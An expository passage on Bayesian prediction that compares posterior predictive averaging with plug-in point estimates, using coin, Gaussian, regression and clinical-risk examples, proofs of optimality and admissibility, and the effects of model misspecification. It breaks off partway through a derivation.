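# When averaging over a posterior predictive beats a point estimate, and when misspecification removes that advantage

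## Predicting from one best estimate or from a weighted average

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to events whose outcome is unknown, such as a patient's recovery or the next flip of a coin. A forecaster rarely knows which model of the events is true. They can pick the model that best fits the data and forecast as if it were true, or they can average the forecasts from every model, weighting each by its probability given the data. Bayesian statisticians call this average the posterior predictive distribution.

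The idea of predicting from a weighted average goes back to the eighteenth century. Laplace (1902), in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, the English translation of an 1814 essay, stated the rule in words and illustrated it with an urn that holds two balls, each either white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and sees white both times. Two white draws have probability 1/4 if one ball is white and the other black, and probability 1 if both are white. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, their probabilities are now 1/5 and 4/5, so the chance that the next draw is white is 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1 = 9/10. Predicting from the more likely case alone would put that chance at 1.

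Under certain conditions, predicting from the weighted average provably gives the lowest expected loss. Yet most deep learning uses single estimates (Mittal, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *In-Context Parametric Inference*). How much worse a single estimate performs depends on how far those conditions hold.

### Hypotheses, priors and posteriors

A hypothesis here is a rule that gives a probability to every possible outcome, and a model class is the set of hypotheses under consideration. A parameter θ usually labels the hypotheses in a class. For a coin, θ is the probability of heads, and the class contains one hypothesis for each value of θ from 0 to 1, assuming the flips are independent and θ stays the same. Suppose the coin lands heads three times in three flips.

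The likelihood, $p(D\mid\theta)$, is the probability of the observed data $D$ under the hypothesis θ. For the three heads it is $\theta^3$. The prior, $p(\theta)$, is the probability that the forecaster gives each hypothesis before seeing the data. A uniform prior treats all values of θ alike, so that $p(\theta)=1$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the data:

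$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{\int p(D\mid\theta')\,p(\theta')\,d\theta'}$$

The denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the coin it equals 1/4, so the posterior is $4\theta^3$, a curve that rises steeply towards θ = 1. The posterior predictive for a new outcome $y$ averages the hypotheses' forecasts over this curve:

$$p(y\mid D)=\int p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

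The next flip therefore lands heads with probability $\int\theta\cdot4\theta^3\,d\theta=4/5$. This is a case of Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next trial a success probability of $(r+1)/(m+2)$ after $r$ successes in $m$ trials. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) states this general form and traces the rule's history. When a forecast also depends on inputs $x$, such as a patient's age or the pixels of an image, $p(y\mid x,\theta)$ replaces $p(y\mid\theta)$ and the rest stays the same.

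A point estimate replaces the whole posterior with one value of θ. The maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE) is the value that makes the data most probable:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{MLE}}=\arg\max_\theta\,p(D\mid\theta)$$

The maximum a posteriori estimate (MAP), or posterior mode, is the value at which the posterior peaks:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{MAP}}=\arg\max_\theta\,p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)$$

The posterior mean is the average value of θ under the posterior, $\int\theta\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$. A plug-in prediction, $p(y\mid\hat\theta)$, treats a single estimate, such as the MLE, the MAP or the posterior mean, as if it were the true parameter. After three heads, the MLE is 1. With a uniform prior, the MAP is also 1, because the prior does not move the peak of the likelihood, and the posterior mean is 4/5.

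A prior that favours fair coins separates the MAP from the MLE. *Lecture 7*, from Grosse's machine learning course notes, uses a prior proportional to θ(1−θ), which peaks at 1/2. After two heads in two flips, the MLE is 1, the MAP is 0.75 and the posterior predictive probability of heads is 0.67. After 55 heads in 100 flips, the three are 0.55, 0.549 and 0.548. By then the posterior has narrowed around one value (posterior concentration), so averaging over it gives nearly the same prediction as using its peak. In models with few parameters, the choice of method therefore matters most when data are scarce. A neural network can have as many parameters as training examples, or more, so the choice may still matter with a large dataset.

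### Measuring how good a forecast is

A loss is a penalty computed from the forecast and the outcome. Let $q$ be the forecast probability of heads. Log loss, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, so it is $-\ln q$ after heads and $-\ln(1-q)$ after tails. Squared error, called the Brier score when forecasting yes-or-no events, is $(q-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the outcome with the higher forecast probability occurred, and zero–one loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The table gives the losses for the next flip of the coin.

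| Forecast for heads | Outcome | Log loss | Squared error | Zero–one loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (MLE) | heads | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (MLE) | tails | infinite | 1 | 1 |
| 4/5 (posterior predictive) | heads | 0.223 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 4/5 (posterior predictive) | tails | 1.609 | 0.64 | 1 |

Under log loss, a single tail gives the MLE forecast an infinite average loss, which no number of later successes can reduce. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, found the same problem in real forecasts when they compared four sets of solar flare forecasts for 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had an infinite mean log loss, although their Brier score of 0.184 was better than the 0.193 of Trinity College Dublin's forecasts. The paper quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable for a scoring rule to penalize a mistaken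 forecast of zero probability so heavily.

Accuracy has the opposite weakness. It depends only on which side of 1/2 a forecast lies, so it treats forecasts of 0.51 and 1 the same, and averaging can improve the probabilities without changing the accuracy. All three losses are proper, meaning that reporting an honest belief minimises the expected loss under that belief. Log loss and squared error are strictly proper, so only the true probability minimises the expected loss.

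Expected loss, or risk, is the average loss over the possible outcomes and, for a forecasting method, over the datasets that it might have received. If the coin's true probability of heads is 0.7, the forecast of 4/5 has an expected log loss of 0.639 nats on the next flip, against 0.611 for a forecast of 0.7 itself. The difference, 0.028 nats, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra expected log loss from forecasting with a distribution $q$ when $p$ is true:

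$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

For a two-headed coin the ranking reverses, because the MLE forecast has zero loss and the forecast of 4/5 has a loss of 0.223 nats on every flip. Since neither forecast is better for every coin, an overall comparison of the two methods depends on how often each kind of coin occurs. Bayes risk accounts for this by also averaging the expected loss over the prior.

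### One flip and two flips

For the next single flip, averaging over the posterior and plugging in the posterior mean both give a 4/5 probability of heads. They agree because the probability of heads is θ, and the posterior mean is the average of θ over the posterior.

The two methods give different probabilities for two further heads. Each hypothesis gives this event probability $\theta^2$, and the average of $\theta^2$ exceeds the square of the average $\theta$ by the variance. The posterior has mean 4/5 and variance 2/75, so the posterior predictive probability is 0.64 + 2/75 = 2/3, while the plug-in probability is 0.64. Multiplying the probabilities one flip at a time also gives 2/3, because the chance of a fourth head is 4/5 and, after a fourth head, the rule of succession raises the chance of a fifth to 5/6. The plug-in calculation uses 4/5 both times because it doesn't update on the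 fourth flip.

| Next two flips | Posterior predictive | Plug-in at 4/5 |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 0.667 | 0.640 |
| heads, tails | 0.133 | 0.160 |
| tails, heads | 0.133 | 0.160 |
| tails, tails | 0.067 | 0.040 |

The plug-in prediction gives too little probability to runs of heads or tails. If the posterior is right, the expected loss from using it to forecast whether two flips both land heads is only about 0.0016 nats. The loss grows with the length of the run. For ten further heads, the posterior predictive probability is 4/14, or 0.29, while the plug-in probability is 0.11. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence*, work out a case with two successes in five trials and a slightly different prior. There, the loss from plugging in the posterior mean rises from 0.0026 nats for a run of two failures to 0.021 for a run of four.

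They also state that averaging has the lower expected loss for every value of θ, which is too strong. Before any flips, a uniform prior on a coin's probability of heads has mean 1/2. If the coin is fair, plugging in 1/2 gives two heads the correct probability of 1/4, whereas averaging gives 1/3. Their proof scores both forecasts on the assumption that outcomes follow the posterior predictive, so it shows that averaging has an advantage on average over the prior, but not for every coin.

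In most models, plugging in the posterior mean gives a different forecast from averaging, even for a single outcome, because the forecast is not a straight-line function of the parameters. Logistic regression, a standard tool for clinical risk scores, adds up weighted patient characteristics and passes the total through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. If a patient's total has a posterior mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the plug-in risk is 0.88 and the averaged risk is about 0.84. Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026) explain in *Progression to the mean* that averaging pulls the risk towards 1/2 because the curve flattens at its ends, so an error towards 1/2 changes the probability more than an equal error away from it.

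A doctor who treats when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm should compare the averaged risk with the treatment threshold. The plug-in risk may fall on the other side of the threshold and lead to a different decision. In simulations with small to medium samples, Sadatsafavi and Riley found that switching from plug-in to averaged risks improved clinical decisions as much as a noticeably larger dataset would have.

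### Three conditions

The guarantee for averaging requires that the model class contains the truth, the prior describes the cases the forecaster meets, and the posterior is exact. *Generalized Variational Inference* (Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas, 2019) describes close counterparts of these conditions as the assumptions behind ordinary Bayesian inference, and argues that modern machine learning routinely violates them.

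A model class is well-specified if it contains the true distribution of the data, and misspecified otherwise. A flipping machine that tends to repeat its last result would make the coin model misspecified, because every hypothesis in the class treats the flips as independent. Grosse gives an example that models daily high temperatures in Toronto as independent draws from one bell curve, using data from the first week of March 2014, which averaged about −6 °C. Many later days that month fell outside the range of the posterior predictive. The weather had warmed up, and because neighbouring days tend to have similar temperatures, the seven readings held less information than seven independent ones would, so the posterior was too narrow. Averaging over θ could not help, since no value of θ described the month. Knoblauch and colleagues note that the harm from a wrong likelihood persists however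 large the sample grows.

A uniform prior describes ordinary pocket coins poorly, though it looks harmless enough in the coin example that the condition on the prior is easy to miss. With a prior equivalent to having already seen 50 heads and 50 tails, three real heads would raise the forecast only to 0.51. Laplace applied the rule of succession to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise again, but he immediately added that the figure should be incomparably greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. Knoblauch and colleagues define a correct prior as one that records the modeller's knowledge exactly, which differs slightly from matching the frequency of the cases encountered. A poor prior matters less as data accumulate, provided that the truth is in the model class and the prior did not rule it out. With a fixed amount of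 data, however, a bad enough prior can do any amount of damage. The weights of a neural network have no individual meaning on which to base a prior, so researchers commonly use a standard bell curve for each.

The coin's integrals can be solved exactly in one line. A neural network may have millions of parameters, and the computation needed for ordinary numerical integration grows exponentially with their number. Researchers therefore either sample from the posterior using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods, which take a guided random walk, or replace the posterior with a simpler curve. The replacement can be crude. A bell curve with the same mean and variance as the coin's posterior puts about 11 per cent of its probability on values of θ above 1, which are impossible. Mittal and colleagues use amortised estimators, which are networks trained to output an estimate or a posterior for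 a new dataset in one pass, and these introduce another source of error.

An out-of-distribution test uses data from a different source than the training data. Mittal and colleagues use the term interchangeably with misspecification, but either can occur without the other. Under covariate shift, a well-specified model can be tested on inputs unlike any in its training data while the rule linking inputs to outcomes stays the same. A misspecified model can also be tested on data from the same source as its training data. The Toronto forecast involved both misspecification and out-of-distribution data.

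## The proof that the posterior predictive minimises expected loss

John Aitchison proved the result for log loss in his 1975 paper *Goodness of prediction fit*. The argument needs only Bayes' rule and the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. A similar argument covers any loss that depends on the forecast and the outcome.

### The proof for log loss

Suppose that a parameter θ comes from the prior $p(\theta)$, the data $D$ come from $p(D\mid\theta)$, and the next outcome $y$ comes from $p(y\mid\theta)$. The forecaster sees $D$ but not θ, and issues a forecast $q(y\mid D)$. The Bayes risk of this method is its average log loss over all three quantities:

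$$B(q)=-\int p(\theta)\int p(D\mid\theta)\int p(y\mid\theta)\,\ln q(y\mid D)\,dy\,dD\,d\theta$$

The loss does not involve θ, so the integral over θ can go first. Bayes' rule gives $p(\theta)\,p(D\mid\theta)=p(D)\,p(\theta\mid D)$, where $p(D)$ is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. Integrating $p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)$ over θ gives the posterior predictive, so

$$B(q)=-\int p(D)\int p(y\mid D)\,\ln q(y\mid D)\,dy\,dD$$

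In other words, once θ is averaged out, the outcomes that follow a given dataset are distributed according to the posterior predictive. Let $B^*$ be the Bayes risk of issuing the posterior predictive itself. Subtracting it leaves

$$B(q)-B^*=\int p(D)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid D)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid D)\big)\,dD$$

The excess Bayes risk of any forecast $q$ is its expected KL divergence from the posterior predictive $p$. This divergence is never negative because $\ln t\le t-1$ for every positive $t$, with equality only at $t=1$. Setting $t=q/p$ gives $-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\int p\ln(q/p)\le\int(q-p)=0$. The excess is zero only if $q$ matches $p$ for essentially every dataset that can occur.

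For example, if a coin has a uniform prior on its bias and is flipped once, the posterior predictive gives probability 2/3 to a repeat of the first result, and its Bayes risk is 0.637 nats. Forecasting 3/4 instead has a Bayes risk of 0.654. The difference, 0.017, is the KL divergence from forecasting 3/4 when the probability is 2/3. Ignoring the flip and forecasting 1/2 has a Bayes risk of 0.693, and the MLE has an infinite Bayes risk because it gives the repeat a probability of 1.

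Someone who knew θ would do better, with an average loss of 0.5 nats. Kuboki (1990), in *An interpretation of a candidate's formula*, showed that the gap between this loss and that of the posterior predictive, here 0.137 nats, equals the information the next outcome is expected to give about θ. The loss from forecasting 3/4 therefore has three parts: 0.5 nats from the randomness of the coin, 0.137 from not knowing θ, and 0.017 from departing from the posterior predictive, which is the only avoidable part.

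The proof uses all three conditions from the previous section. For example, a forecast from an approximate posterior is just another $q$, and its excess Bayes risk equals its expected KL divergence from the exact predictive. If the approximation is poor enough, this excess can be larger than that of a plug-in prediction.

The same steps work when the forecast depends on an input $x$, with $p(y\mid x,D)$ in place of $p(y\mid D)$. The posterior predictive then minimises expected loss at each test input separately, so covariate shift alone does not break the guarantee.

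The outcome $y$ can be a group of events, such as the runs of heads in the previous section, so the theorem also covers joint forecasts.

### The rule for other losses

The argument extends to any loss $L(a,y)$ that depends on an act $a$ and the outcome. Gopalan, in *Admissibility of a posterior predictive decision rule*, writes out the steps. Integrating over θ first gives the Bayes risk of an act $a(D)$ as

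$$\int p(D)\left[\int L(a(D),y)\,p(y\mid D)\,dy\right]dD$$

Minimising the bracket for each dataset minimises the whole expression. The optimal rule is therefore to choose the act with the lowest expected loss under the posterior predictive. Under log loss the act is a distribution, and the best choice is the posterior predictive itself. Under squared error the best single number is the mean of the posterior predictive, under absolute error it is the median, and under zero–one loss it is the most probable outcome.

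Sadatsafavi and Riley apply this reasoning to medical treatment. Suppose that treating a patient who needs it brings a benefit $G$, and treating one who doesn't brings a harm $H$. At a risk $r$, treatment is worthwhile when $Gr$ exceeds $H(1-r)$, that is, when $r$ exceeds $H/(G+H)$. Both sides of the comparison are linear in $r$, so the decision depends only on the average of $r$ over the posterior. If the harm is six times the benefit, the threshold is 6/7, or 0.857. The patient in the earlier logistic regression example had a plug-in risk of 0.88 and an averaged risk of 0.84. A doctor who used the plug-in risk would treat this patient, although the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit.

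The rule covers losses that someone could calculate from the forecast and the outcome. Other measures of error can favour a plug-in prediction. One example is the reversed KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$, which nobody can calculate for a real forecast without knowing the true distribution $p_\theta$. The forecast that minimises its posterior average is a rescaled geometric mean of the hypotheses' forecasts, whereas the posterior predictive is their ordinary mean. In exponential families, which include the Gaussian, Poisson and coin models, the rescaled geometric mean also belongs to the model class. The best forecast under this loss is therefore a plug-in prediction, as *On predictive density estimation with additional information* (2017) notes.

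### Exact risks in the Gaussian model

In the simplest Gaussian model, each observation comes from $N(\theta,1)$, with unknown mean $\theta$ and variance 1. A flat prior gives every real value of $\theta$ the same density. This prior is improper because it integrates to infinity instead of 1, but after $n$ observations with average $\bar x$ it gives a proper posterior, $N(\bar x,1/n)$.

The MLE is $\bar x$, so the plug-in forecast is $N(\bar x,1)$. The posterior predictive is $N(\bar x,1+1/n)$, where the 1 comes from noise and the $1/n$ from uncertainty about θ. The plug-in forecast leaves out the $1/n$, so it is too narrow.

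To compare them, consider any forecast $N(\bar x,v)$. Its KL divergence from the truth is

$$\tfrac12\left[\ln v+\frac{1+(\bar x-\theta)^2}{v}-1\right]$$

Over repeated datasets, $(\bar x-\theta)^2$ averages $1/n$, so the expected KL divergence, or KL risk, is

$$\tfrac12\left[\ln v+\frac{1+1/n}{v}-1\right]$$

Kuboki (1993), in *Inferential distributions for non-Bayesian predictive fit*, gives this formula in slightly different notation. Setting $v=1$ gives the plug-in risk, $1/(2n)$. The risk is lowest at $v=1+1/n$, the variance of the posterior predictive, where it equals $\tfrac12\ln(1+1/n)$. For large $n$, the plug-in risk exceeds this minimum by about $1/(4n^2)$.

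| Observations | Plug-in risk (nats) | Predictive risk (nats) | Gap | $1/(4n^2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.347 | 0.153 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.0500 | 0.0477 | 0.0023 | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 0.00500 | 0.00498 | 0.000025 | 0.000025 |

Averaging removes about 31 per cent of the plug-in's excess loss after one observation, under 5 per cent after ten and about 0.5 per cent after a hundred. The plug-in's 95 per cent interval contains the next observation about 83 per cent of the time after one observation and 94 per cent after ten.

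Neither risk depends on θ, so here the posterior predictive is better for every true parameter. This is stronger than the general theorem, which concerns averages over a proper prior and does not directly apply to a flat one. Aitchison also proved this stronger result, and George, Liang and Xu (2006) build on it in *Improved minimax predictive densities under Kullback–Leibler loss*. They also observe that the posterior predictive in this model is always outside the model class unless the prior puts all its weight on one value. With the flat prior, for example, its variance is $1+1/n$, so it cannot equal $N(\theta,1)$ for any θ.

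All of this assumes that the true variance is 1; if it is smaller, the extra width can make the forecast worse.

The gap can be larger in other models. Suppose the times between calls to a helpline follow an exponential distribution with an unknown rate. The plug-in forecast uses the MLE of the rate, and the posterior predictive uses the prior proportional to one over the rate. The gap between their risks is exactly $1/(n(n-1))$, or 0.011 nats after ten observations. This is nearly five times the Gaussian gap, because an exponential distribution with too high a rate seriously underestimates the chance of a long wait.

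*Asymptotically minimax Bayes predictive densities* (Aslan, 2006) shows that in smooth models with $k$ parameters and $n$ observations, the risks of plug-in and averaged forecasts have the same leading term, $k/(2n)$, and differ only by terms of order $1/n^2$. When both forecasts use the same prior, the difference at that order does not depend on the prior and never favours the plug-in forecast.

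### Many parameters and unusual inputs

Averaging can matter even for large datasets when the number of parameters grows with the data, because the $1/n^2$ rate assumes that this number stays fixed. Linear regression illustrates this. The outcome is the sum of $k$ inputs, each multiplied by an unknown coefficient, plus noise with variance 1.

With a flat prior, the posterior predictive at an input $x$ is normal, centred on the least-squares prediction, with variance $1+h$. The term $h=x^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x$, where $X$ is the matrix of training inputs, is the variance due to uncertainty in the coefficients. The plug-in risk is $h/2$ and the predictive risk is $\tfrac12\ln(1+h)$, so $h$ takes the place of the earlier $1/n$. If every input is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the average of $h$ is $k/(n-k-1)$. The table uses this average for 1,000 observations.

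| Coefficients | Average $h$ | Plug-in risk (nats) | Predictive risk (nats) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.0051 | 0.0050 | 0.00003 |
| 100 | 0.111 | 0.056 | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.501 | 0.347 | 0.154 |
| 800 | 4.02 | 2.01 | 0.81 | 1.20 |

A forecaster who estimates 500 coefficients from a thousand observations is in the same position as one who had a single observation in the one-parameter model. The gap in expected loss between the plug-in prediction and the posterior predictive depends on the number of parameters per observation, so a large dataset does not by itself make the plug-in prediction safe.

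The value of $h$ also depends on the test input. Suppose a model has one coefficient and ten training inputs, each equal to 1 or −1. At a test input of 1, $h$ is 0.1 and the gap is 0.0023 nats. At a test input of 10, $h$ is 10, the plug-in risk is 5 nats and the predictive risk is 1.2. An error in the coefficient shifts the prediction ten times as far at 10 as at 1, and only the averaged forecast widens to allow for it. Averaging helps most far from the training data, as long as the straight-line model remains true at the new input.

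Forecasting many outcomes jointly has a similar effect. In the one-parameter Gaussian model, the risk of a joint forecast for the next $m$ observations is $m/(2n)$ for the plug-in and $\tfrac12\ln(1+m/n)$ for the posterior predictive. After ten observations, the gap between these risks is 0.153 nats for a joint forecast of the next ten, compared with 0.0023 for the next one alone. The error in $\bar x$ shifts all ten forecasts together, but the plug-in treats the ten forecast errors as independent.

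### When averaging changes nothing

In the linear Gaussian model, averaging changes the width of the forecast but not its centre. The mean of the posterior predictive at an input $x$ is

$$\int x^\top\theta\;p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta=x^\top\,\mathrm E[\theta\mid D]$$

With a flat or Gaussian prior, the posterior in the $N(\theta,1)$ model is Gaussian, so its mean is also its peak, and the plug-in prediction from the posterior mean is the same as the MAP prediction. Under squared error, the best prediction is the mean of the posterior predictive, which here equals the plug-in prediction, so the two methods have identical losses. After one observation with a flat prior, both have an expected squared error of 2 on the next outcome, but the plug-in's expected log loss is 0.153 nats higher. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) compares language models' predictions with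 both kinds of forecast and finds the same pattern in linear regression, where the plug-in does worse only because its variance is too small.

The predictive mean equals the MAP prediction when the prediction is linear in the parameters and the posterior mean is also the posterior mode. If the prediction is linear but the posterior is skewed, the predictive mean still equals the prediction from the posterior mean, but the MAP prediction differs.

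Averaging over the posterior can also leave accuracy unchanged. In logistic regression with a Gaussian posterior, it moves predicted probabilities towards 1/2 but never past it, so a forecaster who predicts the more likely outcome makes the same predictions as with the point estimate.

### Risk at one true parameter

The general theorem concerns risk averaged over the prior, and a method with the lowest average risk can do badly at particular values of θ. As an example, suppose that θ is drawn from $N(0,1)$ in the Gaussian model with one observation $x$. The table gives the KL risk of four forecasts, first averaged over that prior and then at two fixed values of θ.

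| Forecast | Average over the prior | θ = 0 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive, correct prior: $N(x/2,\,1.5)$ | 0.203 | 0.119 | 0.869 |
| MAP plug-in, correct prior: $N(x/2,\,1)$ | 0.250 | 0.125 | 1.250 |
| Posterior predictive, flat prior: $N(x,\,2)$ | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| MLE plug-in: $N(x,\,1)$ | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The posterior predictive with the correct prior has the lowest average risk, as the theorem requires. But its risk is higher than the MLE plug-in's whenever θ is more than about 2.14 from 0, as at θ = 3. This happens in roughly 3 per cent of draws from this prior. If the real values of θ were mostly around 3, the prior would be wrong and the MLE plug-in would be the better of the two methods.

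The choice of prior also matters more here than the choice between averaging and plugging in. Replacing the flat prior with the correct one lowers the risk of the averaged forecast by 0.144 nats. With the correct prior, averaging instead of plugging in the MAP lowers the risk by only 0.047 nats, so the MAP plug-in with the correct prior beats the averaged forecast with a flat prior. Comparisons between a Bayesian average and an MLE therefore mix the effect of the prior with the effect of averaging, unless the prior is flat or the comparison includes a MAP estimate with the same prior.

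### Admissibility

Statisticians can compare forecasting methods without choosing a prior. One method dominates another if its risk is no higher at any value of θ and is lower at one or more. A method is admissible if no other method dominates it.

The posterior predictive is admissible under fairly mild conditions. If another method dominated it, that method would have a lower risk at some value of θ and no higher risk elsewhere. Its average risk over the prior would then be lower, which contradicts the theorem. Gopalan's proof assumes a proper prior that is positive everywhere and a risk that varies continuously with θ. Under these assumptions, the improvement cannot be confined to a set of θ values too small to affect the average.

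Admissibility is a weak property. Always forecasting 1/2 for a coin is admissible under log loss, because no other method does as well when the coin is fair. Inadmissibility does count against a method, since it means another method is at least as good whatever the truth is, and better in some cases.

By this standard the MLE plug-in fails in the Gaussian model, because the flat-prior predictive dominates it. Brown, George and Xu (2008), in *Admissible predictive density estimation*, proved a more general result for Gaussian data with known variance: every admissible forecast under KL loss is a posterior predictive for some prior, possibly an improper one. The result does not identify the prior. The flat-prior predictive is admissible when the model has one or two unknown means, but Fumiyasu Komaki showed in 2001 that a different posterior predictive dominates it when there are three or more.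 That predictive uses a prior whose density falls with distance from a chosen point. George and colleagues connect this to Stein's earlier discovery that, when estimating three or more means, pulling all the estimates towards a common point reduces the total squared error whatever the true means are.

When the variance is unknown too, the standard predictive is a Student t-distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. *Inadmissibility of the best equivariant predictive density in the unknown variance case* (2013) describes a proof that another posterior predictive dominates this one in three or more dimensions.

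In *Bayes with No Shame*, Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) compare two forecasts for the next coin flip after $S$ heads in $n$ flips. One is the plug-in MLE, $S/n$. The other is $(S+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$, the posterior predictive under the Jeffreys prior, which puts extra weight on coins that nearly always land the same way. They prove that the posterior predictive has lower expected log loss than the plug-in for every probability of heads θ strictly between 0 and 1 and every number of flips.

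The paper acknowledges that its proof relies entirely on the MLE's infinite losses after unbroken runs. A fair coin lands the same way 20 times in a row only about twice in a million attempts, but even that small probability makes the MLE's average loss infinite. The theorem therefore does not measure how much worse the MLE is when its loss is finite, and it does not apply to bounded losses.

After three flips of a fair coin, the average squared distance between the forecast and θ is 0.083 for the MLE and 0.047 for the posterior predictive. For a coin that lands heads 1 per cent of the time, the figures are 0.003 and 0.017, so neither method dominates under squared error.

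Plug-in forecasts can be inadmissible even when every loss is finite, as in the Gaussian example. *Simultaneous prediction of independent Poisson observables* (Komaki, 2004) gives another example, using counts such as the numbers of accidents at several road junctions. The MLE plug-in has infinite risk here too, because after a count of zero at a junction it gives zero probability to any future accident there. Komaki also studied a plug-in that uses a Bayesian estimate, which is never zero. No other plug-in forecast dominates it, but a forecast outside the model class does. Restricting the choice to single members of the class can therefore increase the risk even when no estimate is zero.

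### Loss on the data already seen

The theorem applies to a new outcome. On the data used to compute the posterior, the plug-in can have lower loss than the posterior predictive. The MLE gives those data the highest probability of any member of the model class. In the Gaussian model with ten observations, the plug-in's average log loss on those ten is expected to be 0.0067 nats lower than the posterior predictive's, but its expected loss on the next observation is 0.0023 nats higher.

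Logistic regression has a similar property. Sadatsafavi and Riley point out that, without any penalty on the coefficients, the plug-in risks add up exactly to the number of events in the data used to fit the model. The averaged risks generally do not, even with a flat prior. But the plug-in risks tend to be too extreme for new patients, and averaging generally corrects some of that. Comparing the two methods on the fitting data alone would show the averaged forecast's disadvantage and miss this benefit.

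## Theory of prediction when no hypothesis in the model class is true

Aitchison's proof assumes that the true parameter is drawn from the prior, so it does not apply when no parameter value is true. Bayes' rule still gives a posterior, and with enough data it usually concentrates around the member of the class closest to the true distribution. The posterior predictive then approaches the plug-in prediction from that member, even when a mixture of several members would forecast better.

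### Why the posterior still concentrates

Suppose the observations are independent draws from a true distribution $p_0$ outside the model class. Let θ* be the parameter of the best single model, the member with the smallest KL divergence from $p_0$. For any other value θ, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p(\theta\mid D)}{p(\theta^*\mid D)}=\frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)}\,\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^n\ln\frac{p_{\theta^*}(x_i)}{p_\theta(x_i)}\right)$$

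By the law of large numbers, the log-likelihood ratio of θ* to θ grows like $n\,[\mathrm{KL}(p_0\|p_\theta)-\mathrm{KL}(p_0\|p_{\theta^*})]$. The bracket is positive if θ* is the only minimiser of the KL divergence, so the posterior density at θ falls exponentially relative to the density at θ*, whether or not θ* is true.

For example, suppose the class contains the distributions $N(\theta,1)$ and the truth is $N(0,4)$. The best single model has θ* = 0. The expected loss at θ = 0.5 is 0.125 nats higher per observation, so after 1,000 observations the exponent has a mean of −125 and a standard deviation of about 32.

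The argument breaks down when several members tie for the smallest divergence. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the posterior ends up confined to a set that may contain more than one point, and that it need not converge to any distribution over that set. For example, suppose a forecaster predicts flips of a fair coin using only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 1/4 or 3/4, with equal prior probability. Both are 0.144 nats from the truth. If heads lead tails by $d$ flips, the posterior odds in favour of 3/4 are $3^d$ to 1, so a lead of four flips gives one hypothesis 98.8 per cent of the posterior. The probability that one side leads by at least four is about 76 per cent after 100 flips and 98 per cent after 10,000. Since the lead never stops changing sides, the posterior keeps swinging between the two hypotheses.

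An equal mixture of the two hypotheses would forecast 1/2, which is exactly right. A forecaster who ignored the flips and kept the prior would therefore beat one who updated by Bayes' rule. Bervoets, Faure and Renou argue that non-Bayesian updating can benefit a lone learner in Berk's setting, where every hypothesis may be wrong.

The posterior concentrates on a single best model only under further conditions. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved concentration for a wide range of models, including some with infinitely many parameters, assuming that the prior puts enough probability near the best model and that the class is not too complex. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the usual condition on the prior is not enough. The shape of the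 class can also prevent concentration. In simulations by Grünwald and van Ommen, which Bochkina (2022) reviews in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, the posterior did not settle on the best single model because the class did not contain the mixtures of its members.

In regular models with a fixed number of parameters, the posterior also becomes approximately normal around the MLE, with a standard deviation that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) proved this in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) drops the smoothness assumptions for models whose log-likelihood is concave in the parameter. The posterior predictive forecast therefore approaches that of the best single model, even if that model predicts poorly.

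Approximating the posterior does not avoid this. Wang and Blei, in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, proved that variational posteriors, which replace the exact posterior with a member of a simpler family, centre on the same parameter value as the exact posterior. Predictive Bayesian inference uses a forecasting rule instead of a prior and likelihood. It simulates future data from the rule and computes the quantity of interest from each completed dataset, and the resulting values form a posterior. Frazier and Wang (2026), in *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference*, showed that this posterior also concentrates, on a value that depends on the forecasting rule. If the rule misses relevant features of the data, 95 per cent intervals may almost never contain the true value.

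### The average of the losses and the loss of the average

Bayes' rule is also the solution to a minimisation problem, which explains why the posterior collapses onto one model even when a mixture would forecast better. Let $Q$ be any distribution over θ and $\Pi$ the prior. The posterior is the $Q$ that minimises

$$\int\left[-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ln p_\theta(x_i)\right]dQ(\theta)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)}{n}$$

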